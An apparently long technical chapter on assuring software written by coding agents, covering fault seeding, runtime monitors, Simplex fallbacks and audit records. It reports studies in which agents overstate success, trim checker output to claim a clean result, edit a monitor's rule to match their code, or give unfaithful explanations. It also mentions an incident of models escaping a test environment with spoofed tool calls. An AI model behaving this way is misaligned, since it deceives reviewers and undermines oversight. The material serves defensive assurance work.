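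Compilers, provers and hardware tests don't interpret a requirement the way a language model does, so they are less likely to repeat its misreading. But a prover will still accept fault B if the contract is written in plain rpm, as the SPARK example showed. A test with the real sensor is more independent, since the sensor sends quarter-rpm however the requirement is worded. None of these studies measured how strongly such tools' misses correlate with those of language models.

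### The healthcare platform

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, October 2026) describes how one person relied on many agents and automatic checks to build a business platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handled note-taking, scheduling and payroll, and was not a cyber-physical system. The operator had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built it alone. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator twice and examined six months of project records.

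The work was divided as follows:

| Participant | Role |
|---|---|
| Main coding agent | Read the project's rules and open tasks at the start of each session, then wrote the code |
| Reviewing agent | Checked each change in a fresh session |
| Auditing agents | Searched wider parts of the system for problems that the normal reviews had missed |
| Council of models from several companies | Answered difficult questions separately, without seeing each other's answers |
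| Operator | Approved plans, tried changes on a private test system and decided what to release |

The agents could not access the live data. When the operator confirmed a fault, an agent fixed it, looked for similar faults elsewhere and added a test where appropriate. Agents could also propose lessons for later sessions, but the operator decided which ones to keep. The builder, reviewer and auditors all used Claude models, so they may have missed the same faults even though they ran in separate sessions. Only the council included models from Google and OpenAI.

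Ferris and Bonilla compared the accumulated checks with three public lists of security weaknesses and the relevant US health-privacy rules, none of which the project had used when it built the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%. This shows that the checks addressed many recognised concerns, but not that the platform was secure. The models may also have learned the public lists in training.

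Several checks had failed without anyone noticing at first. Some backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report's pass rate left out checks that returned no result.

In the most damaging incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure. It repeatedly attempted an automatic repair and disrupted the platform's operation.

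The study describes a single observational case, and the operator who described the process had also helped create it. It had no comparison project, so it cannot show whether the agents and checks reduced the number of defects. It does give examples of faulty safeguards.

### Seeding faults to test the checks

The operator told Ferris and Bonilla, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To test a check, the operator recreated the failure it was meant to catch and confirmed that the check failed. Engineers call this fault seeding. Mutation testing automates something similar by making many small changes to the code and counting how many the tests detect.

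For fault A, a team can change `> 6000` to `>= 6000` in a copy of the engine-speed function. If every test still passes, the suite lacks a test at 6000. For fault B, the team can switch a simulated sensor from rpm to quarter-rpm and see whether any check detects the change.

A team can also use seeded faults to measure the correlation between two checkers' misses. Suppose the team seeds 200 faults and each checker misses 20 of them. If the misses were independent, both checkers would miss about two of the same faults. If they instead miss 11 of the same faults, the joint miss rate is 5.5% and the correlation is 0.5. The second checker then catches 9 of the 20 faults that the first missed, half of the 18 that the team might have expected by assuming independence.

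The estimate applies to real defects only if the seeded faults resemble them. A model that ignores sensor units when it writes code may also leave unit errors out of the faults it generates. Past incidents and engineers who know the hardware are better sources for at least some of the seeded faults.

### Missing results and automatic repair

Fault seeding shows whether a check can detect a fault, but not whether the check ran on the code being released. Suppose a project requires 100 checks, of which 80 run and 76 pass. A report that ignores the missing results gives a pass rate of 95%, although only 76 of the 100 required checks passed. The report should start from the list of required checks and treat each missing or empty result as a problem.

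A result may also belong to an older version of the code. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends linking each result to the exact version of the code, the version of the checker and the environment in which the checker ran. This would reveal when an agent obtained a pass before its last edit.

Automatic repair needs tighter limits than checking, because acting on a false alarm can cause damage as well as waste time. Jarmak advises widening an agent's authority for one kind of action at a time, without counting success at one kind as evidence for another. A tool's record of reliably restarting stalled tests doesn't justify letting it rewrite brake code or change a test's limits. Jarmak also recommends keeping the means of recovery out of reach of whatever might fail. If a repair agent can overwrite both the working version and its backup, one mistaken repair can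 destroy both.

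## Monitoring the software in simulation and in service

Reviews, tests and proofs can all rest on the same wrong assumption about a sensor or an engine. Runtime verification, which uses a monitor to check the software as it runs, can catch a fault that they all missed if someone has written a rule that the fault breaks. Engineers usually run these monitors in simulation first, then on test hardware, then in the field.

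A monitor has four parts. The property is the rule to be checked, and the signals are the measurements and outputs that the monitor compares with it. The verdict is "satisfied", "violated" or, if too little has happened to decide, "undecided". The reaction may be a failed test, a log entry, a warning light or a command that takes control away from the software.

### Two properties for the engine-speed check

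The first property concerns the software: whenever engine speed is below 800 or above 6000 rpm, the error flag must go up within 100 milliseconds (a limit invented for this example). The second concerns the engine itself: its speed must stay between 800 and 6000 rpm. Engineers can write both in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measured quantities and time limits to the kind of logic used earlier for the rule about commits:

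□((rpm < 800 ∨ rpm > 6000) → ◇[0, 100 ms] error)

□(800 ≤ rpm ≤ 6000)

The new symbols are ∨, which means "or", and ◇[0, 100 ms], which means "at some moment in the next 100 milliseconds".

Suppose the speed drops to 700 rpm and a rule requires a flag to go up within 100 milliseconds. The result is undecided until either the flag goes up, which satisfies the rule, or the time runs out, which violates it. *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) describes how to turn such rules into monitors written in the same language as the software, so that they run in step with it.

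STL can also measure how close the system came to breaking a rule, as *mstlo* (2026), a monitoring tool for the language Rust, does. For the second property, the safety margin is the distance to the nearer limit:

margin = min(rpm − 800, 6000 − rpm)

| Reading | Distance from 800 | Distance from 6000 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 rpm | 100 | 5100 | 100 |
| 2500 rpm | 1700 | 3500 | 1700 |
| 5950 rpm | 5150 | 50 | 50 |

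Because every reading has to satisfy the rule, the margin for the whole run is the smallest of the three, 50 rpm. A negative margin would mean a violation. The run passed narrowly, so engineers should test more at high speed.

Neither property rules out false alarms. A function that kept the error flag up permanently would satisfy the first one, and so does fault A, which flags exactly 6000 rpm. A third property can require that the speed was out of range at some moment in the 100 milliseconds before any error:

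□(error → ◆[0, 100 ms] (rpm < 800 ∨ rpm > 6000))

The symbol ◆ refers to past times, as ◇ refers to future ones. To catch fault A with this rule, a test has to bring the engine up to 6000 rpm from below and hold it there. If the speed comes down from 6100 rpm instead, the flag doesn't violate the rule, because the speed was recently above 6000 rpm.

### Simulation and test hardware

Some faults appear only when the software and the equipment run together. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) had agents write controllers for five simulated plants. One was a heating chamber that keeps warming for a while after the heater goes off, so a controller can switch the heater at exactly the specified temperatures and still let the chamber exceed its limit of 56 °C.

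The agents wrote their own tests and decided when to submit, and hidden tests then ran the code against the plant. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed in 14 of 15 runs and the next best in nine, though both models are now old. García-Carrasco and colleagues warn of "false greens", in which an agent's own tests pass because they are incomplete. For a tank pump, an agent might test the levels at which the pump switches on and off but overlook the requirement that it also stop when the level sensor sends no signal for more than a second.

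*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such faults get past a compiler. Eight models wrote programs for 598 tasks on emulated microcontrollers with simulated sensors, buttons and displays. The programs compiled 99.7% of the time, but 19.9% of those that compiled failed when they ran.

| What the agent could use | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Compiler messages only | 79.9% |
| Also the running program's printed output | 80.8% |
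| Also control of the inputs and a view of the hardware's state | 89.1% |

Printed output added little because the simulated sensors stayed at their resting values. In one task, an agent set the wrong control bit in a light sensor, so the ultraviolet reading was always zero. Zero is plausible indoors, and the fault appeared only when the agent simulated ultraviolet light. In 309 tasks, feedback from the simulator turned a failure into a pass. A third of these failures involved reversed thresholds or pin settings, and another 27% involved driver errors such as wrong scaling formulas.

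Fault B, the mismatch in units, is a scaling error too, and an idling engine hides it.

| True speed | Number from the sensor | Code with fault B | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 rpm (idling) | 3600 | No error | No error |
| 2000 rpm | 8000 | Error | No error |
| 300 rpm | 1200 | No error | Error |

An engineer who only idles the engine on the test bench will not see the fault. If the bench holds the shaft at 2000 rpm, confirmed by a separate instrument, the code immediately reports a false error, which violates the third property. At 300 rpm, the code fails to report an error when it should, which violates the first property. The monitor has to take its speed reading from the separate instrument, or it may repeat the code's mistake.

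Zhao and colleagues had one agent build each simulated component and another test it without seeing its code, using driver software already proven on real devices. This was meant to keep misunderstandings, such as a wrong unit, out of the components. When they loaded 60 of the programs onto physical boards, 59 gave the same result as in simulation. The other, a faulty compass program, appeared to work on the board because the board's chip was a clone that was less strict than the original's data sheet. A test result from one supplier's part may therefore not hold for another's.

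Agents also overlooked bugs that were visible in their own simulation output. Of the 501 tasks that still failed with full access to the simulator, 43% contained such a bug, and in another 35% the agent had tried only normal inputs. A monitor that checks written properties would help with the first group because it doesn't depend on the agent noticing the bug. The second group needs better test inputs.

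In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the finished software runs on its real control unit while a simulator imitates the rest of the vehicle. According to *FaultGene* (2026), pure simulation cannot fully capture how faults spread through real hardware. Engineers can inject faults during these tests, for example by freezing the speed signal at 2000 rpm to check whether the software detects the fault. *FaultGene* uses a language model to generate such tests, and *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) derives them from written safety requirements for the system-integration stage of ISO 26262. *EmbC-Test* (2026), from work at Hydac Software, warns that a generated test can compile and run but have the wrong expected result, so someone still has to check each test's pass criteria.

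### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

In service, a monitor often has to do more than record a violation. The Simplex architecture includes a simple, verified safety controller that can take over from the complex controller used in normal operation. A monitor checks for danger, and decision logic chooses which controller's commands reach the equipment. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a version in which the decision logic checks whether the equipment would stay safe if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. If so, the complex controller keeps control.

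The safety controller can be crude. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which uses a preset roll and pull to stop aircraft from flying into the ground. This manoeuvre cannot complete a mission, but it only has to avoid the ground, and engineers can verify it far more thoroughly than the software that normally flies the aircraft.

In the engine, an agent might write the complex torque controller, and the safety controller might simply cut the fuel. Suppose the engine can gain 4 rpm per millisecond, the monitor checks every 10 milliseconds, and a fuel cut takes 50 milliseconds to work. The speed can then rise by this much before the cut takes effect:

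4 × (10 + 50) = 240 rpm

The monitor therefore has to cut the fuel at 5760 rpm to keep the engine below 6000. If it waited until 5950 rpm, the engine could reach 6000 in 12.5 milliseconds, too soon for a fuel cut to prevent it. But with the lower threshold, the monitor also cuts the fuel when the engine is speeding up gently and would never have reached 6000.

Simplex is attractive for agent-written code because the safety argument can rest on the monitor and the fallback. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that, under certain conditions, the bound on the risk stays the same whatever produces the commands. These require that the controller be unable to bypass the gate that checks its commands, that the fallback be certified, and that the gate work out the whole set of safe commands in advance. A team could then accept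 a new version of the torque controller every week without repeating that part of the safety argument.

Testing commands one at a time is a weaker safeguard because the risk of accepting an unsafe one grows with each attempt. If a check wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands and the controller sends it ten unsafe commands, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the check's errors are independent. The same calculation applies during development when an agent keeps resubmitting faulty code to a randomised simulation until one version passes.

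Simplex protects the equipment only if the safety controller and the decision logic run correctly. *S3A* (2012) therefore moves both to a separate chip. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof of the backup controller. Developers must then verify those checks. In one case study, neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands to simulated F-16 aircraft, but the architecture prevented collisions.

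### DURA-CPS: a monitored car at a simulated junction

Srinivasan, Patapati and colleagues (2025), in *DURA-CPS*, combined monitoring with deliberate attacks in the driving simulator CARLA. A small language model, a version of Llama 3.2, chose a car's manoeuvres at a junction without traffic lights. Separate programs, which the framework calls roles, did the following:

- A safety monitor predicted the paths of nearby vehicles and people and flagged manoeuvres that would bring the car too close.
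- A security program triggered false sensor data, such as an obstacle that did not exist.
- A performance program timed the crossing and recorded harsh movements.
- A recovery program applied the emergency brake when a manoeuvre looked unsafe.

The researchers ran six situations 15 times each.

| Situation | Runs flagged unsafe | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 1 | 0 |
| Congestion | 3 | 1 |
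| Conflicting traffic | 5 | 2 |
| False obstacle | 13 | 1 |
| Falsified path of another car | 9 | 3 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 4 | 1 |
| All 90 runs | 35 | 8 |

More runs were flagged than ended in a collision, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute mainly to the emergency brake, based on inspecting near misses by hand. Without runs with the brake off, nobody can tell how many of the 35 flagged runs would have ended in a crash. When the brake failed, the danger had often developed too quickly or involved several vehicles. In three runs with falsified paths, the planner became so cautious that the car never crossed.

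The monitor and the recovery program used the same geometric checks, so both would miss the same dangers. The simulator also ran the language model at every 100-millisecond step of simulated time, however long the model took to answer, whereas a real car would keep moving while it waited.

The language model in this study was part of the product and made new decisions as the car moved. A program written by a coding agent is fixed before release, and engineers can test it far more, so these rates don't predict how such a program would perform. The monitor would work the same way with ordinary source code, because it checked only the proposed manoeuvres.

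### Language models that help write monitors

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes two ways for language models to help with monitoring. Writing properties takes time and skill, so a model could draft them from requirements in ordinary language. A model could also predict what is likely to happen next, so that the monitor can act earlier. For example, after a pedestrian appears near a crossing, a model trained on driving records might predict braking, and the monitor could estimate the risk of a violation before it occurs.

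Ferrando insists that building and enforcing the monitor "must remain formal". Ordinary, predictable software would turn an approved property into a monitor, which would ignore any prediction that looks unreliable and check only observed behavior. The paper presents a vision and reports no experiment. Ferrando also acknowledges that a language model may answer too slowly for a car or a medical robot.

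Translation is the more practical of the two proposals, because engineers can check a formula before anyone uses it. *ReasonSTL* (2026) lists what makes real requirements hard to translate, including physical units, loose expressions of time and conditions that depend on an event. The engine-speed check, "Flag a bad speed promptly once the engine is running", has all three problems. It omits the unit, gives no number for "promptly" and does not define "running". A model can fill each gap with a plausible guess, so a reviewer should see those guesses listed beside the formula.

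### Where monitoring falls short

A monitor checks only for hazards that somebody thought of. The three engine-speed properties would still hold if the same control unit opened the throttle by itself while the engine stayed at 3000 rpm. Monitor rules should therefore come from the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. Rules copied from the software requirements would repeat any mistakes in them, and *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) attributes most software errors to incorrect requirements.

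An agent that writes both the function and its monitor can misread a requirement the same way in both, which is the common-cause failure described in the previous section. The agent may also change the monitor's rule to match its code, for instance by raising the limit from 100 to 500 milliseconds after the code runs too slowly in a test. People should approve the properties the monitor checks before the agent starts, and keep them where the agent cannot edit them.

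A monitor with a correct rule can still fail if its data is old. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied commands to factory equipment, such as a restart that a planner proposes just before an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. When the last check used a copy of the plant's state, there was always an interval, from a few milliseconds to more than 100, in which a pause went unnoticed. Only a check inside the controller's own cycle eliminated that interval. With the engine figures above, a reading that is 100 milliseconds old could be wrong by 400 rpm. But a monitor inside the same controller may share its clock and memory faults, so engineers have to balance the need for fresh data against the need to keep the monitor separate.

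Some systems have no safe state to switch to. A factory robot can usually stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that loses power in the fast lane creates a new danger. The fallback then has to keep the system working in a limited way, for example by holding the engine at a moderate speed, which makes the safety controller more complicated and harder to verify.

### From false alarms to a new requirement

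Software with Fault C, the forgotten stop-start system, can pass every test on a bench without such a system. In service, the engine stops at a red light and the function raises an error at 0 rpm, as the first property requires. If 10,000 cars each stop this way 20 times a day, they produce 200,000 false errors daily. Logs that also record road speed and the stop-start command show that each stop was intentional.

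Adjusting the alarm's sensitivity cannot solve this. A deliberate stop and a stall both read 0 rpm, so a monitor that sees only engine speed has to treat them alike. If it flags 99% of stalls at 0 rpm, it also flags 99% of red-light stops. Wan and colleagues prove a general form of this limit for situations that a monitor cannot tell apart. The monitor needs another signal, and the requirement has to use it:

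□((rpm > 6000 ∨ (running ∧ rpm < 800)) → ◇[0, 100 ms] error)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The signal `running` is true when the engine has received the command to run and has had time to start. Without this delay, every restart would cause a false error as engine speed climbed from zero. The upper limit applies at all times.

The change creates a new hazard because the software no longer reports a stall if `running` sticks at false. The team therefore has to revisit the hazard analysis before changing the code. The traceability links then show that the function, its tests, any proof contract and the monitor also need rechecking. The team can replay recorded journeys through the new monitor to see whether the false alarms stop and the real stalls still appear. It also has to revise the safety argument, which a later section covers.

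An agent can make most of these edits quickly, but it should receive the corrected requirement as well as the complaint, because an agent told only to stop the false alarms might delete the lower limit.

A field report may also point to a mistake outside the product's code. Zhao and colleagues attributed each failed trial of a new task to a defect in the task or its tests, a defect in the simulator, or a mistake by the agent. While building tasks for the first type of board, they made 58 fixes, 52 of them to the tests. A team that receives a field report should likewise ask why its tests and simulator missed the problem. Rushby credits part of aviation's safety record to the industry's similar habit of investigating incidents as well as accidents and using the lessons in later standards and certifications.

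### Credit for a separate monitor

Under the standards, the main benefit of a separate monitor is that the function it watches can be developed with less rigour. Rushby points out that a malfunction is often more serious than the loss of a function. A monitor that detects a malfunction and switches the function off leaves only the loss. DO-178C therefore allows developers to assign the monitored software the level for loss of its function, while the monitor takes the level of the worst failure it guards against.

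ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a safety requirement between redundant elements "with sufficient independence" (quoted in Microchip's *System Design Approach*). An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, or one at QM and one at ASIL D. The second split suits agent-written code because the complex function can stay at QM while a small monitor meets ASIL D. The monitor and its reaction must then be able to meet the safety goal alone. Under a similar rule in IEC 61508, summarised in Microchip's *Rationale*, two sufficiently independent elements that each qualify for SIL 2 can together reach SIL 3, but a team may raise the level this way only once.

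IEC 61508 also recognises the "diverse monitor", which may share a computer with the function it watches. Houtermans (2025), in *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, says a team should be able to show that the monitor has a separate specification, separate memory, an independent clock and the authority to force a safe state, and that it was built with different development tools.

Houtermans illustrates the technique with a chemical dosing pump. The monitor limits the commanded flow and its rate of increase, and forces the pump off if the command is above zero while the measured flow is zero. As printed, the last rule would keep the pump from ever starting, because the measured flow is always zero before the pump runs. Like fault C, the rule doesn't account for a normal operating state. A single start-up test of the monitor would reveal the error.

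## Explanations and audit records made after the work

A team that learns of a fault from the field has to find out how it got into the code, perhaps years after the agent's session ended. The team may have an explanation, a claim about why the code is as it is, such as "the function rejects 6000 rpm because the requirement excludes it". It may also have an audit record, which is evidence of what happened, such as a log of which version of the requirement the agent read and which tests it ran. People call both "post hoc", but they fail in different ways. Even if nobody has tampered with either, the explanation can be false and the record can leave out the event that mattered.

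### Plausible and faithful explanations

A coding agent can explain its work in comments beside the code, in a summary for the reviewer, or in the reasoning it wrote before acting, if the team saves it. Reviewers have good reason to want these explanations. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), practitioners complain that AI-written code arrives without a design rationale and with no author to ask.

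An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. Suppose an agent copies `rpm >= 6000` from a neighbouring function and adds the comment "6000 rpm is outside the permitted range". The comment sounds reasonable, but it misstates the requirement and does not mention the neighbouring function. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), such mismatches generally arise because a model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments that found a similar weakness in people, who gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered.

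### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers cannot read a model's true reasons directly, so they change something in the input and see whether the explanation reports its influence. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without help.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor favours it.
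3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. Another model then judges whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint:

7,161 / 10,276 ≈ 69.7%

| Test | Model | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025, as cited by Young | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
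| Chen and colleagues, 2025, as cited by Young | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young, 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Young, 2026 | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of the 12 | 39.7% |
| Young, 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of the 12 | 89.9% |

The method strongly affects the measured rate, as the two results for DeepSeek-R1 show. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, though the supplier may also have updated the model between the two studies. Judging the same 10,276 cases a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. These percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models within one study than as measures of a fixed property of a model.

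Models acknowledged hints least often (35.5% of cases) when the hint referred to an answer they had supposedly given before. This is a concern for coding agents, which constantly build on their own earlier work.

The final answers omitted the hint even more often than the reasoning did. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned it, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the model, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did. A team that saves only the agent's closing summary may therefore lose the reasoning, the part most likely to mention what influenced the code.

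Another test asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other models predict the answers of 18 language models to slightly altered questions, with and without the explanation of the original answer. They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

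If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations carried some information. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. The questions were choices between two options on topics such as heart disease and staff turnover, so the figures may not apply to code.

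In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied more natural behaviour, including coding errors. One proposed explanation was that misleading parameter names had caused an error. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent it, which the researchers could test by editing the prompt and running the model 30 times. They also gave some investigating agents tools that read the model's internal activity. Those agents predicted the effects of such edits no better than agents that had read only the transcript.

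### What agents claim about their own work

Reviewers rely more often on an agent's report of what it did than on its explanation of why. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with those sessions' logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%).

To classify such claims, they examined a separate set of 339 that users had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported.

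| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service and reported that it would start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt. |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent cut a code checker's output down to a line showing only that the check had run, and reported "All clean". |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent presented one possible cause of missing sound as the established cause. |
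| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a new fix as running well, but the health check had examined an older version. |

Some claims fit more than one row. In many cases the agent had done real work and passed real tests, but the results did not support the agent's broader claim. The plugin example is like testing the engine-speed function with a simulated sensor and reporting that it works with a real sensor.

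Other studies found less misreporting. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found a serious mismatch between description and code in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests. However, their automatic score, which compared broad features such as the types of file mentioned and changed, detected only 55% of the mismatches in a human-labelled sample. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes tests in which agents could take a shortcut and report the job as done. Most of the 14 configurations never did so in 12 runs. Together, these results suggest that agents overstate what their work proves much more often than they report work they did not do.

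Software can catch many of these unfaithful claims if it has the log. The detector built by Yang and colleagues, which uses GPT-6 Astra, found 87% of them, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model with a one-line request found 60%. Both the detector and the human annotators worked only from transcripts, because nobody could restore the original software environments.

### The power-grid audit

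A faithful explanation can also mislead if the system it describes has bad data. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested this on a simulated controller that tracks German electricity demand and adjusts generation. At each step, a language model wrote one sentence explaining the controller's action to the operator. The language model was part of the running system, not a development tool.

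For ten steps, the researchers added 600 MW to the demand reading, and the controller's estimate drifted by up to 490 MW, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini each explained all ten steps. Their 30 explanations described the incorrect estimate accurately, but none of the models questioned the reading or advised a check. In one explanation, GPT-4o called the controller's reaction "routine" when the reading was 52,780 MW and the true demand was 52,180 MW.

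Raval and colleagues are cautious about what this result proves. They tested only one size of error, 490 MW, and did not compare the models with a simple statistical detector, so the error may be too small for any reasonable method to flag. Their prompt told the models to focus on practical implications, "not the math", which discouraged checking the numbers. They did not test remedies or human operators, and at least two of the three models are now old.

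The same three models also justified 80% to 95% of 20 actions that the controller's planner ranked as worse than an available alternative. That evidence is weaker because asking the models why the controller had chosen the action implied that there was a good reason for it. The researchers also had no exact record of how they selected the 20 cases.

The explaining model received one step at a time and no second measurement of demand, so its input gave little reason to doubt the reading. One proposed remedy is to supply an independent estimate. An agent explaining the engine-speed function has the same problem with fault B. It can correctly report which readings the code flags, but it cannot detect the wrong unit without the sensor's manual.

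### Explanations that a reviewer can check

An explanation can help a reviewer find a fault in the code even if it is not faithful. A reviewer who reads that line 14 accepts 6000 rpm can check line 14, whatever led the agent to write that line. Faithfulness matters more when the team wants to know why the agent went wrong or what it is likely to do next.

Explanations are most useful when they make an assumption explicit and refer to something outside themselves, such as a requirement, a line of code or a proof.

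| Statement by the agent | How to check it | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| "Line 14 rejects only speeds above 6000, as requirement ENG-12 demands" | Compare the line with the requirement | A, the mistaken `>=` |
| "The sensor reports in rpm, according to its manual" | Open the manual | B, the wrong units |
| "0 rpm is always an error, because the engine runs whenever the ignition is on" | Ask an engineer who knows the car | C, the forgotten stop-start system |
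| "GNATprove proved the postcondition for this version" | Run the prover again | A, if the contract contains the right limits |

A reviewer can check each of these statements, and finding a false one helps the reviewer locate the fault quickly. A comment such as "validates engine speed safely" is too vague to check.

*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a system that grades an agent's evidence. An ordinary program, not the language model, assigns the grades. A claim supported only by prose gets the lowest grade, one that cites an existing file and line gets the middle grade, and one that the program has reproduced by running the code gets the top grade. Another person can recheck the evidence without running the model again. The researchers acknowledge that the middle grade shows only that the cited line exists, not that the agent has interpreted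 it correctly. For fault A, top-grade evidence would be a run in which the function receives 6000 and raises an error.

Accurate descriptions may also speed up review. Gong and colleagues found that pull requests with badly mismatched descriptions took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the rest. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The association remained after the researchers controlled for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. However, the study was observational, so the mismatched pull requests may have been worse in other ways.

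Controlled experiments are less encouraging. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge generated assertions, which are statements about what the code should do. Explanations did not help overall. Poor ones reduced the odds of a correct judgement by about 42% and made the programmers more confident. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), an experiment with 34 people, found that the fullest explanations produced the most trust but also more rejections of the AI's advice. The experiment was not designed to show whether those rejections were right. A safety team should therefore ask for short explanations with references, and have reviewers open the references.

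### What an audit record should hold

An audit record has to let someone reconstruct the work without relying on the agent's account of it.

| Item | What to save | What it can settle later |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tool | The exact model version that ran, and the version of the software around it | Which other code came from the same version |
| Instructions | The request, the standing rules and the version of the requirement | Whether the fault was already in the request |
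| Context | The files and manuals the agent opened | Whether the agent had the facts it needed |
| Tool calls | Each command with its inputs and result | What the agent ran, and in what order |
| Changes | The added and deleted lines | When the fault entered the code |
| Check results | Each result, tied to the code version and the checker's version | Whether a check covered the released code |
| Approvals | Who approved what, and when | Who was responsible, and whether they were independent |

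The model's saved reasoning belongs in the record too. The log can prove that the model wrote it before editing the file, but not that it describes the real cause of the edit.

Recording the code version beside each check result would expose claims about code the model never ran. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development cases, but it had never run the version it delivered.

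Such a record for the engine-speed function might look like this, with invented values:

```
code version:    4e7a...
requirement:     ENG-12, version 3
model:           version of 3 November 2026
files read:      ENG-12, sensor_types.h
files changed:   speed_check.c
compiler:        passed on 4e7a...
unit tests:      300, 2000, 7000 rpm: passed on 4e7a...
session log:     digest b83d...
owner:           A. Novak
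reviewer:        A. Novak
```

An auditor can learn from these ten lines that no test covered 6000 rpm, so the tests could not have caught fault A. The agent did not open the sensor's manual, which makes fault B more likely. If fault C turns up, the auditor can look up who approved version 3 of the requirement. The owner and the reviewer are the same person, so this review would not count as independent at DO-178C Level A or B.

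### Signing and tamper evidence

A plain text log is weak evidence because anyone with access can change it. Teams can detect such changes with digests and signatures. A digest is a short code calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit digest that changes if even one character of the file changes. Finding another file with the same digest is practically impossible.

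The team lists the digests of its logs in a statement and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. If somebody later edits a log, its digest will no longer match the one in the statement, and if somebody edits the statement, the signature check will fail.

The method makes tampering evident but does not prevent it. Someone can still delete a log, although the signed statement will show that it is missing. If the statement is deleted too, the loss can be detected only if every release is required to have one. A signature also does not guarantee that the contents are true or complete, since a record that falsely reports passing tests can still be signed.

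The agent must not have access to the signing key or the log store, and a separate program should record each tool call as it happens. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment. The reviewers found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

### Agentic process evidence

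Kainan and Hershman propose a standard form for such records. Both work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing builds, and their design depends on a build store. The record format uses open standards for signed statements, so a team could implement it with other products. The paper, published in October 2026, describes the components but does not report on their use in practice.

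The process has five steps:

1. A collector records each session, either through hooks in the agent's software or through a proxy that sees its traffic.
2. When someone commits the code, the collector writes a statement that names the commit and lists the digest of every session that affected it.
3. It signs the statement and sends it, with the logs, to the store.
4. Before the merge or the release, a gate checks the signature, the commit and every digest.
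5. The gate applies the team's rules, such as "a named person has reviewed this", and blocks the change if a rule fails or the record is missing.

The paper works through four uses, which it calls profiles.

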